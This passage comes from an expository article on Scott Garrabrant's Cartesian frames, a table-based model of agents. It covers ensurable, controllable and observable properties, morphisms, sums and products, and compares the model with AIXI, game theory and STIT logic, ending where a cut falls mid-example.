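# Control, observation and time in Cartesian frames

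## The fixed input-output model of an agent, and the table that was to replace it

A Cartesian frame is a mathematical model of an agent and its environment in the form of a table. Each row is an option open to the agent, each column is a possible state of the environment, and each cell contains the possible world that results from the two together. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety theory, introduced the idea in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), the first of twelve posts published between 22 October and 11 November that year. He starts with the table and tries to work out from it what the agent can control, what it can observe, and in what order, whereas most models of an agent start by stipulating its inputs and outputs.

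### Two machines and two tapes

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) presents the standard picture, which it calls the cybernetic agent model. Agent and environment interact in cycles. In cycle k, the agent produces an action by following a policy, which is a rule that may depend on the whole history of the interaction so far. The environment responds with a perception, which may depend on the same history and the new action, and then cycle k+1 starts.

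If the agent and the environment are both computable, they can be modelled as two Turing machines (idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes). The agent writes its actions on one tape, which the environment reads, and the environment writes perceptions on a second tape, which the agent reads. These two tapes are the only connection between the machines. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot access.

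Up to this point, as Hutter notes, agent and environment are symmetrical. The symmetry weakens once the perception is split into an observation and a reward, and the agent is given the task of collecting as much reward as possible. AIXI, the theoretical agent Hutter built on this model, does this without knowing which environment it faces. It considers every program that might be generating its perceptions, gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so that shorter programs count for more, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is meant to define ideal behaviour, and no computer could run it exactly.

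AIXI fixes in advance which symbols count as actions, which count as perceptions, and the order in which they occur. It also assumes that the same agent persists from the first cycle to the last.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) objected in *Embedded Agency* that no physical agent is like this. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and never has to think about himself, because he is not in it. Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot hold a full model of it. She is made of the same stuff as everything else in it, so she can reason about herself and alter herself, and other things can alter her too. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei, including AIXI, "dualistic".

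The problem with the channels is clearest when an agent has copies. A world much larger than Emmy may contain a second robot with the same source code and the same experiences, which decides whatever Emmy decides. Demski and Garrabrant say that whether her output is the movement of one robot or of both depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself". One cannot ask this question within the two-tape model, because whoever set up the tapes has already decided what counts as her output.

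They also worry about choice itself. Alexei can treat the game as a function and compare what different button presses would yield. But Emmy's action is itself a fact about the world, and only one action ever happens. If she knows herself well enough to be certain she won't take some action, she assigns it probability zero, and computing its expected value by ordinary conditioning means dividing by zero.

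Hutter now describes AIXI in much the same terms. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the original agent "a Cartesian dualist", since nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI is optimal for environments whose probabilities some program can approximate from below, a class that does not include AIXI itself. AIXI's hypotheses therefore exclude any world that contains a second AIXI.

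Several recent revisions of the model place the agent inside the world but keep its input and output channels. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct one, in which a single distribution predicts both actions and perceptions. They prove that an adversarially chosen sequence of actions can make this predictor fail even in an environment that only echoes each action back, and that rescaling its predictions into proper probabilities restores learning when the environment is deterministic. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) also includes a model of actions and observations as one joint process. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) represents the agent as an automaton within a larger computation, with an input space, an output space and an internal state. In all three, the modeller still specifies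 the actions and observations at the outset, a step Garrabrant proposed dropping in 2020.

### The definition, and two tables about an umbrella

Let W be a set of possible worlds, each a complete outcome or history at a chosen level of detail. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple (A, E, ·), where A is a set of options for the agent, E is a set of states of the environment, and · is a function that takes an option a and a state e and returns a world a · e in W. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), a later presentation for philosophers, describes this as a generalised decision matrix. Mathematicians already knew such objects as Chu spaces. Garrabrant added the interpretation in terms of agents and the questions it raises.

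Garrabrant avoids calling the members of A "actions" and instead calls them ways the agent can choose to be. A row may represent a single movement or a policy that covers a whole year, and the worlds in the cells are correspondingly momentary states or year-long histories. The definition doesn't include a clock or a sequence of cycles.

The agent in a frame is still formally separate from its environment, so the frame is called "Cartesian", after the Cartesian soul that is separate from the physical world. It is called a "frame" because the separation depends on one way of dividing up W, and the same W can be divided in many other ways.

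The example that runs through Garrabrant's first post has two kinds of weather, rain (r) and sun (s), and an agent who either carries an umbrella (u) or carries none (n). There are four worlds: ur (umbrella, rain), us (umbrella, sun), nr (none, rain) and ns (none, sun). If the agent has to decide without regard to the weather, the frame is this:

| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| u | ur | us |
| n | nr | ns |

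Call it the blind frame. Now suppose that the agent finds out the weather before deciding. Two more options become available, which are to carry the umbrella exactly when it rains (u↔r) and to carry it exactly when the sun shines (u↔s):

| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| u | ur | us |
| n | nr | ns |
| u↔r | ur | ns |
| u↔s | nr | us |

The informed frame has a row for every way of assigning "umbrella" or "none" to the two kinds of weather, which makes 2 × 2 = 4 rows. The agent's knowledge of the weather appears only as extra rows. W and E are the same as before, and nothing in the frame represents a window, an eye or a weather report.

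The same table can be read in two ways. The more obvious reading takes u and n as the real actions and the other two rows as policies built out of them. The other takes "match the weather" (u↔r) and "oppose the weather" (u↔s) as basic, which makes always carrying an umbrella the complicated policy of matching if it rains and opposing if it's sunny. For Garrabrant, part of the point of the framework is that neither reading has priority.

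### Properties, partitions, duals and duplicates

In this framework, a property is a subset of W. "It rains" is the set {ur, nr}, and "the agent has an umbrella" is {ur, us}. Garrabrant uses properties for both what an agent controls and what it observes, whereas the older model had a separate alphabet of symbols for each. There is then less need to decide, for example, whether a speaker's output consists of mouth movements or words, because both are properties of the world and the speaker may well control both.

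A property answers a yes-or-no question. Questions with more answers need a partition, which divides W into non-empty parts that do not overlap. The weather gives the partition with parts {ur, nr} and {us, ns}, while the umbrella gives {ur, us} and {nr, ns}. A refinement of a partition divides its parts further. Splitting W into its four single worlds refines both the weather and umbrella partitions, neither of which refines the other.

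The image of a frame is the set of worlds that occur somewhere in its table. For both umbrella frames, the image is all of W. Removing the sun column from the blind frame shrinks its image to {ur, nr}, but W still has four members. So W may contain worlds that no combination of option and environment in a given frame produces.

Every frame has a dual, which swaps agent and environment by transposing the table. The dual of the blind frame is

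| | u | n |
|---|---|---|
| r | ur | nr |
| s | us | ns |

Here the weather takes the agent's place and the person with the umbrella becomes the environment, though this doesn't imply that the weather wants anything. Transposing again restores the original. Hutter's two machines had the same symmetry before rewards were added, but the cybernetic model makes little use of it. Garrabrant uses it regularly, because transposing the table turns any definition or theorem about agents into one about environments.

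The last notion, biextensional equivalence, defines when two tables describe the same situation. Two rows are duplicates if they agree in every column, and two columns are duplicates if they agree in every row. Suppose that the agent in the blind frame can carry the umbrella in either hand, and that the worlds in W do not record which. The table then has two duplicate rows that read ur, us. Garrabrant and colleagues argue that acts which always lead to the same outcomes are, as far as the agent is concerned, the same act. They therefore merge duplicates, and call two frames biextensionally equivalent if the resulting tables are identical apart from the names of the rows and columns. The frame with two hands is equivalent to the blind frame, but the informed frame is not, since its four rows all differ. If W did record which hand held the umbrella, the two rows would no longer be duplicates,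 so equivalence depends on how much detail the worlds include.

### From the table back to the tree

In *Cartesian Frames*, the slides for an October talk, Garrabrant (2020) lists three "conceptual parents": Hutter's cybernetic agent model, the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, and game theory. Game theory supplies the clearest statement of the aim.

Game theorists write down games in two main ways. The extensive form is a tree that shows who moves when, and what each player knows when moving. The normal form is a table of strategies, each of which is a complete plan for what a player would do in every situation. The textbook chapter *Representations of Games* describes a strategy as a controller treated as a single unit.

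Garrabrant's illustration is the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide 12 units of money, and here may offer the other player either 6 or 3. The other hears the offer and accepts or rejects it, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. The normal form, with the proposer's payoff first in each cell, is

| | Offer 6 | Offer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept either | 6, 6 | 9, 3 |
| Accept 6, reject 3 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
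| Reject 6, accept 3 | 0, 0 | 9, 3 |
| Reject either | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Converting a game tree into a table is routine. Garrabrant wants to go from the table back to the tree, using a table with no labels that shows only which combinations of choices lead to the same outcome. He asks when we can still infer facts about the original tree from this pattern, such as the order of the moves and what each player knew.

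The umbrella tables give a first idea of how this might work. If we replace the payoffs in the ultimatum game's table with the game's four possible courses, and read "offer 6" as rain, "offer 3" as sun and "accept" as carrying the umbrella, we get the informed frame. In both cases one side settles something first and the other responds to it, and the two conditional rows reflect this order.

The cells contain worlds rather than payoffs, which matters because rejecting 6 and rejecting 3 are different events that happen to have the same payoff. The payoff table does not distinguish them. In *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms*, Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger warn against this confusion between ties that come from the structure of a game and ties that are coincidences of payoff.

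Game theorists had worked on getting from the table back to the tree long before 2020. They usually start from the reduced normal form, a table where strategies that always lead to the same result are merged, much as Garrabrant merges duplicate rows. *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games* (Mailath, Swinkels and Samuelson, 1993) identified a property of information sets (the sets of positions that a player cannot tell apart) and subgames, called strategic independence. It showed that the reduced table captures this property, even though different trees can share one reduced table.

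But the tree itself may be out of reach. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger take a game in which player 1 stops or continues, then player 2 stops or continues, then player 1 stops or continues once more. It has four possible courses, ω1 to ω4. If player 1 stops at once, that player's plan for the later move makes no difference, so two of the four strategies merge:

| | 2 stops | 2 continues |
|---|---|---|
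| 1 stops at once | ω1 | ω1 |
| 1 continues, then stops | ω2 | ω3 |
| 1 continues twice | ω2 | ω4 |

No tree has exactly this table as its normal form. A player who decided at two different points would have at least four strategies, but player 1 has three and player 2 has two, so each player decides only once. If player 1 decides first, two of the three choices must end the game immediately, because there are only four courses in total. That would make two rows constant, but the table has only one constant row. If player 2 decides first, one of the columns must be constant, and neither is. Simultaneous moves would produce six different courses, one for each cell, rather than four.

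For Cartesian frames, this is a reason to read the aim modestly. One cannot in general expect to recover a whole tree from a frame once duplicate rows are removed. Garrabrant was in any case asking about properties of the tree, such as time and information, and when one can infer them.

A comparison with Pearl explains why one would want to derive control, observation and time from a frame. Pearl starts from a joint probability distribution over many variables, which is static and has no arrows, and derives from its structure a diagram of what causes what. Garrabrant hopes to do something similar with a frame, but Pearl's variables are given in advance, while W is a bare set of worlds, so any variables have to be derived in the analysis.

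Garrabrant lists three things the theory takes as basic: the agent's ability to choose freely between options, the ways those options can correspond to world histories, and a notion of when two histories count as the same in a coarser description. The theory is meant to derive inputs, outputs and an agent that persists over time from these. It leaves out utilities and probabilities because it concerns what an agent could do, not what it will or should do. The hope is that derived notions will tolerate approximation better than stipulated ones and depend less on exactly where one draws the line around the agent.

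Free choice is the most debatable item on that list. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a precedent in the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, for whom an act is a proposition that the agent can make true at will. But half of Emmy's trouble was that only one of her actions ever happens, and it is unclear what the others are. A frame lists the others as rows and assigns each a world in every column. Whoever writes down the table must already know those entries, so the framework addresses the problem of the missing channels but leaves unsolved the problem of choice that Demski and Garrabrant described.

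## October 2020: what an agent can ensure, prevent and control

In the two-tape model, an agent's outputs are the symbols it writes on its tape. A Cartesian frame has no tape, so in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* Garrabrant replaces these outputs with properties of the world that the agent can make either true or false. These properties can be distant effects of the agent's movements. For instance, if S is the set of worlds in which woolly mammoths exist, an agent that controls S controls whether there are mammoths.

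### Rows inside a property and rows outside it

Let C = (A, E, ·) be a frame over W, and let S be a property, meaning a subset of W.

- S is ensurable if there is an option a in A such that a · e is in S for every e in E.
- S is preventable if there is an option a in A such that a · e is outside S for every e in E.
- S is controllable if it is both ensurable and preventable.

S is ensurable if some row of the table lies wholly inside S, and preventable if some row lies wholly outside it. The agent must choose a single row that works in every column, so an agent that can ensure S can do so without knowing anything about the environment. Preventing S is the same as ensuring its complement, the set of all worlds not in S. S is therefore controllable exactly when the agent can ensure both S and its complement.

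The blind frame, in which the agent decides about the umbrella without regard to the weather, has the rows {ur, us} and {nr, ns}. The informed frame has those two and also {ur, ns} and {nr, us}. Since W has four worlds, it has sixteen subsets, and one can sort them all by hand:

| | Ensurable | Preventable | Controllable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind frame | {ur, us}, {nr, ns}, the four sets of three worlds, W | {ur, us}, {nr, ns}, the four single worlds, the empty set | {ur, us}, {nr, ns} |
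| Informed frame | {ur, us}, {nr, ns}, {ur, ns}, {nr, us}, the four sets of three worlds, W | {ur, us}, {nr, ns}, {ur, ns}, {nr, us}, the four single worlds, the empty set | {ur, us}, {nr, ns}, {ur, ns}, {nr, us} |

The blind agent controls only whether it has an umbrella. The informed agent also controls {ur, ns}, the property of carrying an umbrella exactly when it rains. Neither agent can ensure or prevent rain. Every row in both frames has one cell with rain and one with sun, so no row lies wholly inside or outside {ur, nr}.

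An agent in a frame with at least one column has a controllable set exactly when two of its rows have no world in common. If S is controllable, one row lies entirely inside S and another entirely outside it, so the two rows share no world. Conversely, if two rows share no world, the worlds in either row form a controllable set.

A row inside S is also inside every superset of S, so supersets of ensurable sets are ensurable. Someone who can ensure that mammoths exist can ensure that mammoths or cave bears exist. Likewise, a row that avoids S also avoids every subset of S, so subsets of preventable sets are preventable. Neither rule holds for controllable sets, because enlarging S can make it impossible to prevent and shrinking S can make it impossible to ensure. For example, the blind agent controls {ur, us}, but it can't prevent {ur, us, nr}, which would take a row containing only ns, and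 it can't ensure {ur}.

The rules for changing the table are more uniform. Adding an option leaves the old rows in place, so the agent can still ensure, prevent and control everything it could before. Removing a column also preserves these abilities, because a row that lies entirely inside or outside a set still does when it is shortened. Adding a column can take them away, because it adds an outcome to every row, and that outcome may fall on the wrong side of the set.

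### The meteor

Garrabrant adds a third column to the informed frame. In it a meteor hits the earth before the agent is born, and the question of the umbrella never comes up. There is one new world, m:

| | r | s | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | ur | us | m |
| n | nr | ns | m |
| u↔r | ur | ns | m |
| u↔s | nr | us | m |

All four rows now contain m, so any set the agent can ensure must include m and any set it can prevent must exclude it. A controllable set must be both ensurable and preventable, so this agent has none. Garrabrant counts nine ensurable sets, which are the informed frame's nine with m added to each. If there is no meteor, the agent can still do everything the informed agent could.

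This result is awkward, since most agents can think of some way they might never have existed. Any column in which every option leads to the same world has the same effect, even if the agent exists in that world, because it puts that world into every row.

One solution Garrabrant offers is to treat ensurables, or ensurables and preventables together, instead of controllables, as the agent's outputs. The agent in the meteor frame can still ensure {ur, us, m}, the property that it carries an umbrella if no meteor strikes. Garrabrant nevertheless emphasizes controllables because he finds they have other convenient features.

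The other way is to assume that there is no meteor, which means deleting its column. Garrabrant defined this operation, "assume", in *Committing, Assuming, Externalizing, and Internalizing*, eighteen days after the first post. This leaves the informed frame, now over a set of five worlds. The world m no longer occurs in the table, so each of the original four controllable sets counts both with and without m, which gives the agent eight.

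Deleting the column gives the intuitive answer, but control then depends on an assumption that the modeller has to supply. A frame has no probabilities, so it doesn't indicate which columns one may reasonably ignore, and a one-in-a-billion meteor takes up a column just as rain does. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) extends ensuring, preventing and controlling to tables with many agents and adds a graded notion, "manageability". An agent manages S if it can bring S about given that the other agents behave in particular ways with some certainty θ. If one treated the meteor as another player's move, such a threshold could restore the agent's power over its umbrella, as long as the meteor was unlikely enough. This would require a probability for each column, which Garrabrant deliberately left out.

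### Comparing agents by fitting one into another's place

The closure rules compare a frame with a slightly altered copy of itself. To compare frames more generally, Garrabrant uses the standard notion of a map between Chu spaces. A morphism from C = (A, E, ·) to D = (B, F, ⋆) is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a in A and f in F.

The function g turns each option of C's agent into an option of D's agent, and the function h turns each environment of D into an environment of C. Given an option of C's agent and an environment of D, the equation requires that the resulting world be the same whether one uses g to combine them in D or h to combine them in C. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* describes a morphism as an interface that lets C's agent play D's game while, from its own point of view, it is still playing C's.

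Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a driver who can go by the seaside or the highway. The worlds in this example are numbers that show how much she likes each outcome. She later discovers a country road, which is the last row below.

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

There is a morphism from the two-row frame to the three-row frame that sends each old route and each kind of weather to itself. Her two old rows both contain 5, so by the test above she controlled nothing. She now controls {6}, because she can ensure it by taking the country road and prevent it by taking the highway.

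Garrabrant reads a morphism from C to D as showing that D's agent is at least as strong as C's. The extra strength can come from additional rows, as with the driver, or from having fewer columns to worry about. There is a morphism from the meteor frame to the frame without the meteor, for example. He warns that "stronger" covers two different things here, and gives a case in which they come apart. Suppose that the usual outcome is w₀, but that agent and environment can "handshake" to produce w₁:

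| | e₀ | e₁ |
|---|---|---|
| a₀ | w₀ | w₀ |
| a₁ | w₀ | w₁ |

A frame with a single cell, w₀, has morphisms to and from this one, although the two frames are not equivalent. One can think of the small frame as the large one plus either a promise by the environment to play e₀, which makes the agent stronger, or a commitment by the agent to play a₀, which makes the agent weaker.

*Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020) then uses morphisms to give a second definition of ensurability. S is ensurable in C if there is a morphism from 1_S to C. In the frame 1_S, which comes from *Biextensional Equivalence*, the agent has one option, b, and the environment has one state for each world in S. The environment's state determines which world results, so the agent has no influence over the outcome, but the outcome is always in S.

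The two definitions agree. A morphism from 1_S to C consists of a row a = g(b) of C and a function h that assigns a world in S to each column e. The equation for morphisms becomes h(e) = a · e. Since h takes values in S, every cell in row a belongs to S, which is the original definition. Conversely, if row a lies inside S, setting g(b) = a and h(e) = a · e gives a morphism.

For S = {ur, us} and the blind frame, the bystander's one option maps to u, and h sends r to ur and s to us. The construction fails for the property of rain, {ur, nr}, because neither row has a world from that set in the sun column, so h has nowhere to send s.

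Morphisms can be chained, and this is where the second definition starts to pay. If 1_S maps into C and C maps into D, then 1_S maps into D. Hence whatever C's agent can ensure, D's agent can ensure too, and the same goes for what it can control. The converse fails. Let two players each show heads or tails, with outcome x if the coins match and y if they don't:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | x | y |
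| Tails | y | x |

If W is {x, y}, the row player can ensure only W, and so can a bystander whose frame has the single row x, y. But there is no morphism from the coin game to the bystander's frame, because that would require a column with x in both rows, and the coin game has none. The player's choice makes a difference in every column, but the player can't guarantee anything by it, so it doesn't show up in the list of ensurables. Comparing frames by morphisms is therefore more discriminating than comparing their ensurables. It may also be harder. In 2020 Garrabrant knew of no efficient general method for deciding whether a morphism exists, and he conjectured that the problem might be NP-complete, which would make an efficient method very unlikely.

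### Who chooses the game

Two operations combine frames C and D into a larger one. In the product C & D, the environment chooses which of the two games to play. The agent needs a plan for each, so its options are pairs (a, b) of an option from C and an option from D, and the columns are those of C together with those of D. In the sum C ⊕ D, the agent chooses the game. Its options are those of C together with those of D, and the environment needs a reply to each game, so the columns are pairs (e, f) of a column from C and a column from D. Garrabrant's example of a sum is Rebecca, who can make a move in a chess game or put her plate on the board and have lunch.

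A row of the product is a row of C followed by a row of D. It lies inside S exactly when both parts do, so

Ensure(C & D) = Ensure(C) ∩ Ensure(D).

A morphism from 1_S into the product of C and D amounts to one morphism from 1_S into C and one into D. In the umbrella example, take one frame that has only the rain column, with rows ur and nr, and another that has only the sun column, with rows us and ns. Their product is the informed frame. In the rain frame the agent can ensure any set that contains ur or nr, and in the sun frame any set that contains us or ns. There are three choices of rain worlds (ur, nr or both) and three of sun worlds, so the agent can ensure nine sets in both frames, the same nine as in the table of ensurables.

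A row of the sum is a row of C or a row of D with its entries repeated. It lies inside S exactly when the original row does, so

Ensure(C ⊕ D) = Ensure(C) ∪ Ensure(D).

In the sum of the rain frame and the sun frame, the agent chooses the weather as well as the umbrella. The sum has one column and four rows, and the agent can ensure every set except the empty one.

The formula for sums has an exception, the null frame, which has no options and no environments. Let C have one option, one environment and one world w, and let D be null. C's agent can ensure any set that contains w, and D's agent can ensure nothing because D has no rows. Their sum has one row. Each of its columns would pair an environment from C with one from D, but D has no environments, so the sum has no columns. A row with no cells lies inside every set, even the empty one, so the sum's agent can vacuously ensure every set.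 Garrabrant calls the exception annoying and suggests not thinking of null as a real frame.

Controllables can be defined by morphisms in a similar way. Let 2_S be the sum of 1_S and the corresponding frame for the complement of S. Its agent has two options, to put the world in S or to keep it out, and decides nothing else. S is controllable in C if there is a morphism from 2_S to C. Applying the rule for products to S and to its complement shows that S is controllable in C & D exactly when it is controllable in both C and D.

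The post originally made the matching claim for sums as well, that when neither frame is null, Ctrl(C ⊕ D) is the union of Ctrl(C) and Ctrl(D). Ramana Kumar disproved it in a comment, with two small frames over the worlds x and y. With the rows and columns relabelled, they are

| C | e₁ | e₂ |
|---|---|---|
| c₁ | y | x |
| c₂ | x | x |

| D | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| d₁ | x | y |
| d₂ | y | y |

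In C, the agent can ensure {x} by choosing c₂. It can't prevent {x}, because that would take a row with y in both cells, so it controls nothing. D is the same with x and y exchanged. Its agent can prevent {x} by choosing d₂ but has no way to ensure it, and also controls nothing. Their sum is

| C ⊕ D | e₁f₁ | e₁f₂ | e₂f₁ | e₂f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ | y | y | x | x |
| c₂ | x | x | x | x |
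| d₁ | x | y | x | y |
| d₂ | y | y | y | y |

The agent can now guarantee x with c₂ and y with d₂, so it controls both {x} and {y}. Similarly, someone who can choose between sitting on a panel where a member can force an approval and one where a member can force a refusal has control over the result. Neither panel alone would give them that control.

The claim was mistaken because, by the rule for ensurables, an agent can control S in the sum if it can ensure S in C or D and prevent S in C or D, even if it can't do both in the same frame. Every property controllable in C or D is therefore still controllable in the sum, but others may be too. Garrabrant agreed and deleted the claim, whose proof had been the single word "Trivial". He explained that early versions of the theory dealt only with ensurables and that controllables came much later. He judged the claim to be self-contained, so the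 error seems not to have affected other results.

### Older theories of power

Game theorists were listing what people can force long before 2020. In *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory* (1982), Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg studied committees whose members vote in concert. An effectivity function records, for each coalition and each set of outcomes, whether the coalition can force the final outcome into that set. Keiding and Peleg (2003) specify in *On the Continuity of Representations of Effectivity Functions* that a coalition can force the outcome into each of the sets listed for it "separately". The blind agent can likewise ensure {ur, us} and can ensure {nr, ns}, but not both at once.

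The two standard ways to make "can force" precise differ in who has to commit first. *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions*, by Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini, defines one of them, alpha-effectivity. A coalition is alpha-effective for X if it has a joint strategy that leads to an outcome in X whatever strategies the others use. In a two-player game between the agent and the environment, X is ensurable exactly when the agent alone is alpha-effective for X. The definitions differ only in degenerate cases, because a strategic game must give each player at least one strategy, whereas a frame may have no rows or no columns.

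Beta-effectivity reverses the order, so a coalition is beta-effective for X if, for every joint strategy of the others, it has some reply that leads to an outcome in X. In a frame, this means that every column has at least one cell in S, possibly in different rows. The blind agent is beta-effective for {ur, ns}, because each kind of weather has a matching umbrella choice, but it is not alpha-effective for that set. An agent is beta-effective for every set it can ensure. Garrabrant notes a form of this fact, that an agent can never ensure what its environment can prevent. If it could, a row wholly inside S would cross a column wholly outside S, and the world in the shared cell would have to be both in S and outside it.

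In the two umbrella frames, the informed agent has a row for every way of replying to the weather, so it can ensure exactly the sets for which the blind agent is beta-effective. Beta-effectivity thus describes the power the blind agent would have if it could see the other side's move first. Ensurability describes what an agent can do with the information already built into its rows.

Coalition logic, due to Marc Pauly, expresses alpha-effectivity in a formal language. The formula [C]φ means that coalition C can force φ to be true. Pauly gave five conditions on effectivity functions, which he called playability. Several are already familiar, including closure under supersets and the condition that two coalitions with no members in common can combine their powers, so that if one can force X and the other Y, together they can force an outcome in both. Pauly's theorem stated that the playable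 functions are exactly those that come from strategic games.

Goranko and colleagues corrected an earlier proof by showing that this fails for some games with infinitely many outcomes. Their counterexample has one player, and the outcomes are the natural numbers. The player can force any infinite set, while the empty coalition, which stands for what happens regardless of anyone's choices, can force any set that leaves out only finitely many numbers. All five conditions hold. But in a real game, the set of all outcomes that can occur is the smallest set the empty coalition can force. In a Cartesian frame, this set is the image. The counterexample has no smallest set, because the empty coalition can still force any of its sets after one more number is removed.

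An effectivity function doesn't single out the sets that a coalition can both force and block, and Garrabrant's emphasis on these makes a large difference. The same paper uses a game in which two people each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert:

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | s₁ | s₂ |
| Stravinsky | s₂ | s₃ |

Each player can force {s₁, s₂} or {s₂, s₃}, and so can rule out either of the two ways of ending up together. Neither player controls anything in Garrabrant's sense, because both rows contain s₂, the outcome in which they miss each other. This is partly because the outcomes don't record who went where. If they did, s₂ would split in two and each player would control which concert they attend.

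Philosophers have worked on a related question in the logic of "seeing to it that", or STIT. Its models are trees of moments whose branches are possible histories. An agent's choice at a moment narrows the histories passing through that moment to a smaller group, and the agent sees to it that φ if φ is true in every history in the group. Deliberative STIT adds that φ must be false in at least one history that was open at that moment. Without this condition, an agent would see to it that two and two make four whatever it chose.

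For comparison with STIT, a frame can be read as a single moment, with a history for each cell and a choice for each row. STIT describes what an agent does in a given history, whereas ensurability and controllability concern what it could do. S is ensurable if the agent could see to it that S in the plain sense, without the deliberative condition. The more important difference is that deliberative STIT requires only one cell outside S, anywhere in the table, while control requires an entire row outside S, because the agent must also be able to guarantee that S does not happen.

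By carrying an umbrella, the blind agent deliberatively sees to it that the world is in {ur, us, nr}, which means the agent is not in the sun without an umbrella. It could have been, since the world ns is in the table. But the agent does not control this property, because none of its options guarantees ns. Of the seven sets the blind agent can ensure, it could deliberatively see to six, all except W, and it controls two.

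The gap is widest in the meteor frame, where the agent controls nothing but could deliberatively see to eight of its nine ensurable sets, including the property that it carries an umbrella if no meteor strikes. Garrabrant's first way out would treat all ensurables as outputs, including W, which holds whatever the agent does. The deliberative condition would remove only W, and it wouldn't require assuming that no meteor strikes.

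## October 2020: observation as the ability to act on a condition

In the two-tape model, an agent's inputs are the symbols it reads from its tape. The closest thing to an input in a Cartesian frame so far is the informed agent's two extra rows, u↔r and u↔s. Garrabrant defined observation in terms of such rows. Roughly, an agent can observe a property if it can make its behaviour depend on that property in any way it likes.

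### Copying one row inside a property and another outside it

Let C = (A, E, ·) be a frame over W, let S be a property, and let a₀ and a₁ be two options. An option a implements the conditional policy "if S then a₀, otherwise a₁" when, for every e in E,

- if a · e is in S, then a · e = a₀ · e, and
- if a · e is outside S, then a · e = a₁ · e.

S is observable in C if, for every choice of a₀ and a₁ in A, some option a in A implements this policy. The condition S applies to the world that a produces, not to the worlds that a₀ and a₁ would have produced. The main results about observation depend on this distinction.

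To check that the informed agent can observe rain, let S be {ur, nr}. The agent has four options, so there are sixteen ordered pairs to check. In the table below, the left column gives the option to copy if it rains, the top row gives the option to copy if the sun shines, and each cell gives the option that does both.

| Rain: copy ↓ / Sun: copy → | u | n | u↔r | u↔s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | u | u↔r | u↔r | u |
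| n | u↔s | n | n | u↔s |
| u↔r | u | u↔r | u↔r | u |
| u↔s | u↔s | n | n | u↔s |

For instance, copying u in rain and n in sun means having an umbrella only when it rains, which is the row u↔r. Each of the sixteen cells contains one of the agent's options, so rain is observable.

The blind agent has only u and n. It would need the row ur, ns to copy u in rain and n in sun, and the row nr, us to do the reverse. Its table has neither row, so rain is not observable in the blind frame.

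A single missing row is enough to stop an agent from observing a condition. If the blind agent gains the option u↔r but not u↔s, it can take the umbrella when it rains and leave it at home otherwise. It still can't observe rain, because it can't do the opposite. Rohin Shah, whose Alignment Newsletter summarised Garrabrant's posts in December 2020, calls the criterion "very black-or-white" for this reason. He compares observables to the inputs of a neural network. If we think of the network as choosing its parameters, and hence which function it computes, its output can depend on its inputs in arbitrary ways.

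Garrabrant had tried the idea in an earlier post, *Knowledge is Freedom*, which was online by February 2018. In that version, the agent selects an action for each environment, and it knows a fact if it can follow every conditional policy based on that fact. Suppose the agent can push a red button in every environment, or a green button in every environment. If it knows whether the sky is blue, it must also be able to push red when the sky is blue and green otherwise. Garrabrant notes that an agent could then lose knowledge by committing never to follow certain policies. For example, an agent that knows whether it is sunny loses that knowledge if it rules out the policy of carrying an umbrella only when it is sunny.

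### Combining observations, and losing them

If an agent can observe S and T, it can also observe "not S", "S or T" and "S and T". It can observe "not S" because "if not S then a₀, otherwise a₁" is the same policy as "if S then a₁, otherwise a₀".

For "S or T", let a₂ be an option that implements "if S then a₀, otherwise a₁", and let a₃ be one that implements "if T then a₀, otherwise a₂". Both exist because S and T are observable. Take any environment e and look at the world a₃ · e.

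- If it is in T, it equals a₀ · e.
- If it is outside T but in S, it equals a₂ · e. That world is in S, so a₂ copies a₀ there, and the result is again a₀ · e.
- If it is outside both, it equals a₂ · e, and a₂ copies a₁ there, so the result is a₁ · e.

So a₃ copies a₀ in worlds in S ∪ T and a₁ everywhere else, as "S or T" requires. "S and T" follows because it is the negation of "not S or not T".

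If W is finite, these rules mean that the observable properties are exactly the unions of parts of some partition of W, with the empty set counted as a union of no parts. For the informed frame, the partition separates rain from sun, so the observable properties are the empty set, rain, sun and W. The blind agent's partition has W as its only part, so its observable properties are just the empty set and W.

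*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* points out that observables include both raw sensory data and what the agent could work out from them, which models of agents usually separate. Ensurables similarly include everything that follows from what the agent can ensure. An agent that observes a thousand separate facts therefore observes every logical combination of them, however long the computation would take. This is a strong idealisation for a theory that grew out of concerns about agents smaller than their worlds. But if the agent can't finish a computation before it acts, the modeller can leave out the rows that depend on the result, and fewer properties will then meet the definition of observable.

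Removing a column never makes an observable property unobservable, because an option that implemented a conditional policy in all the columns still does so in the ones that are left. Adding a row is another matter. Take a frame whose agent always carries an umbrella:

| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| u | ur | us |

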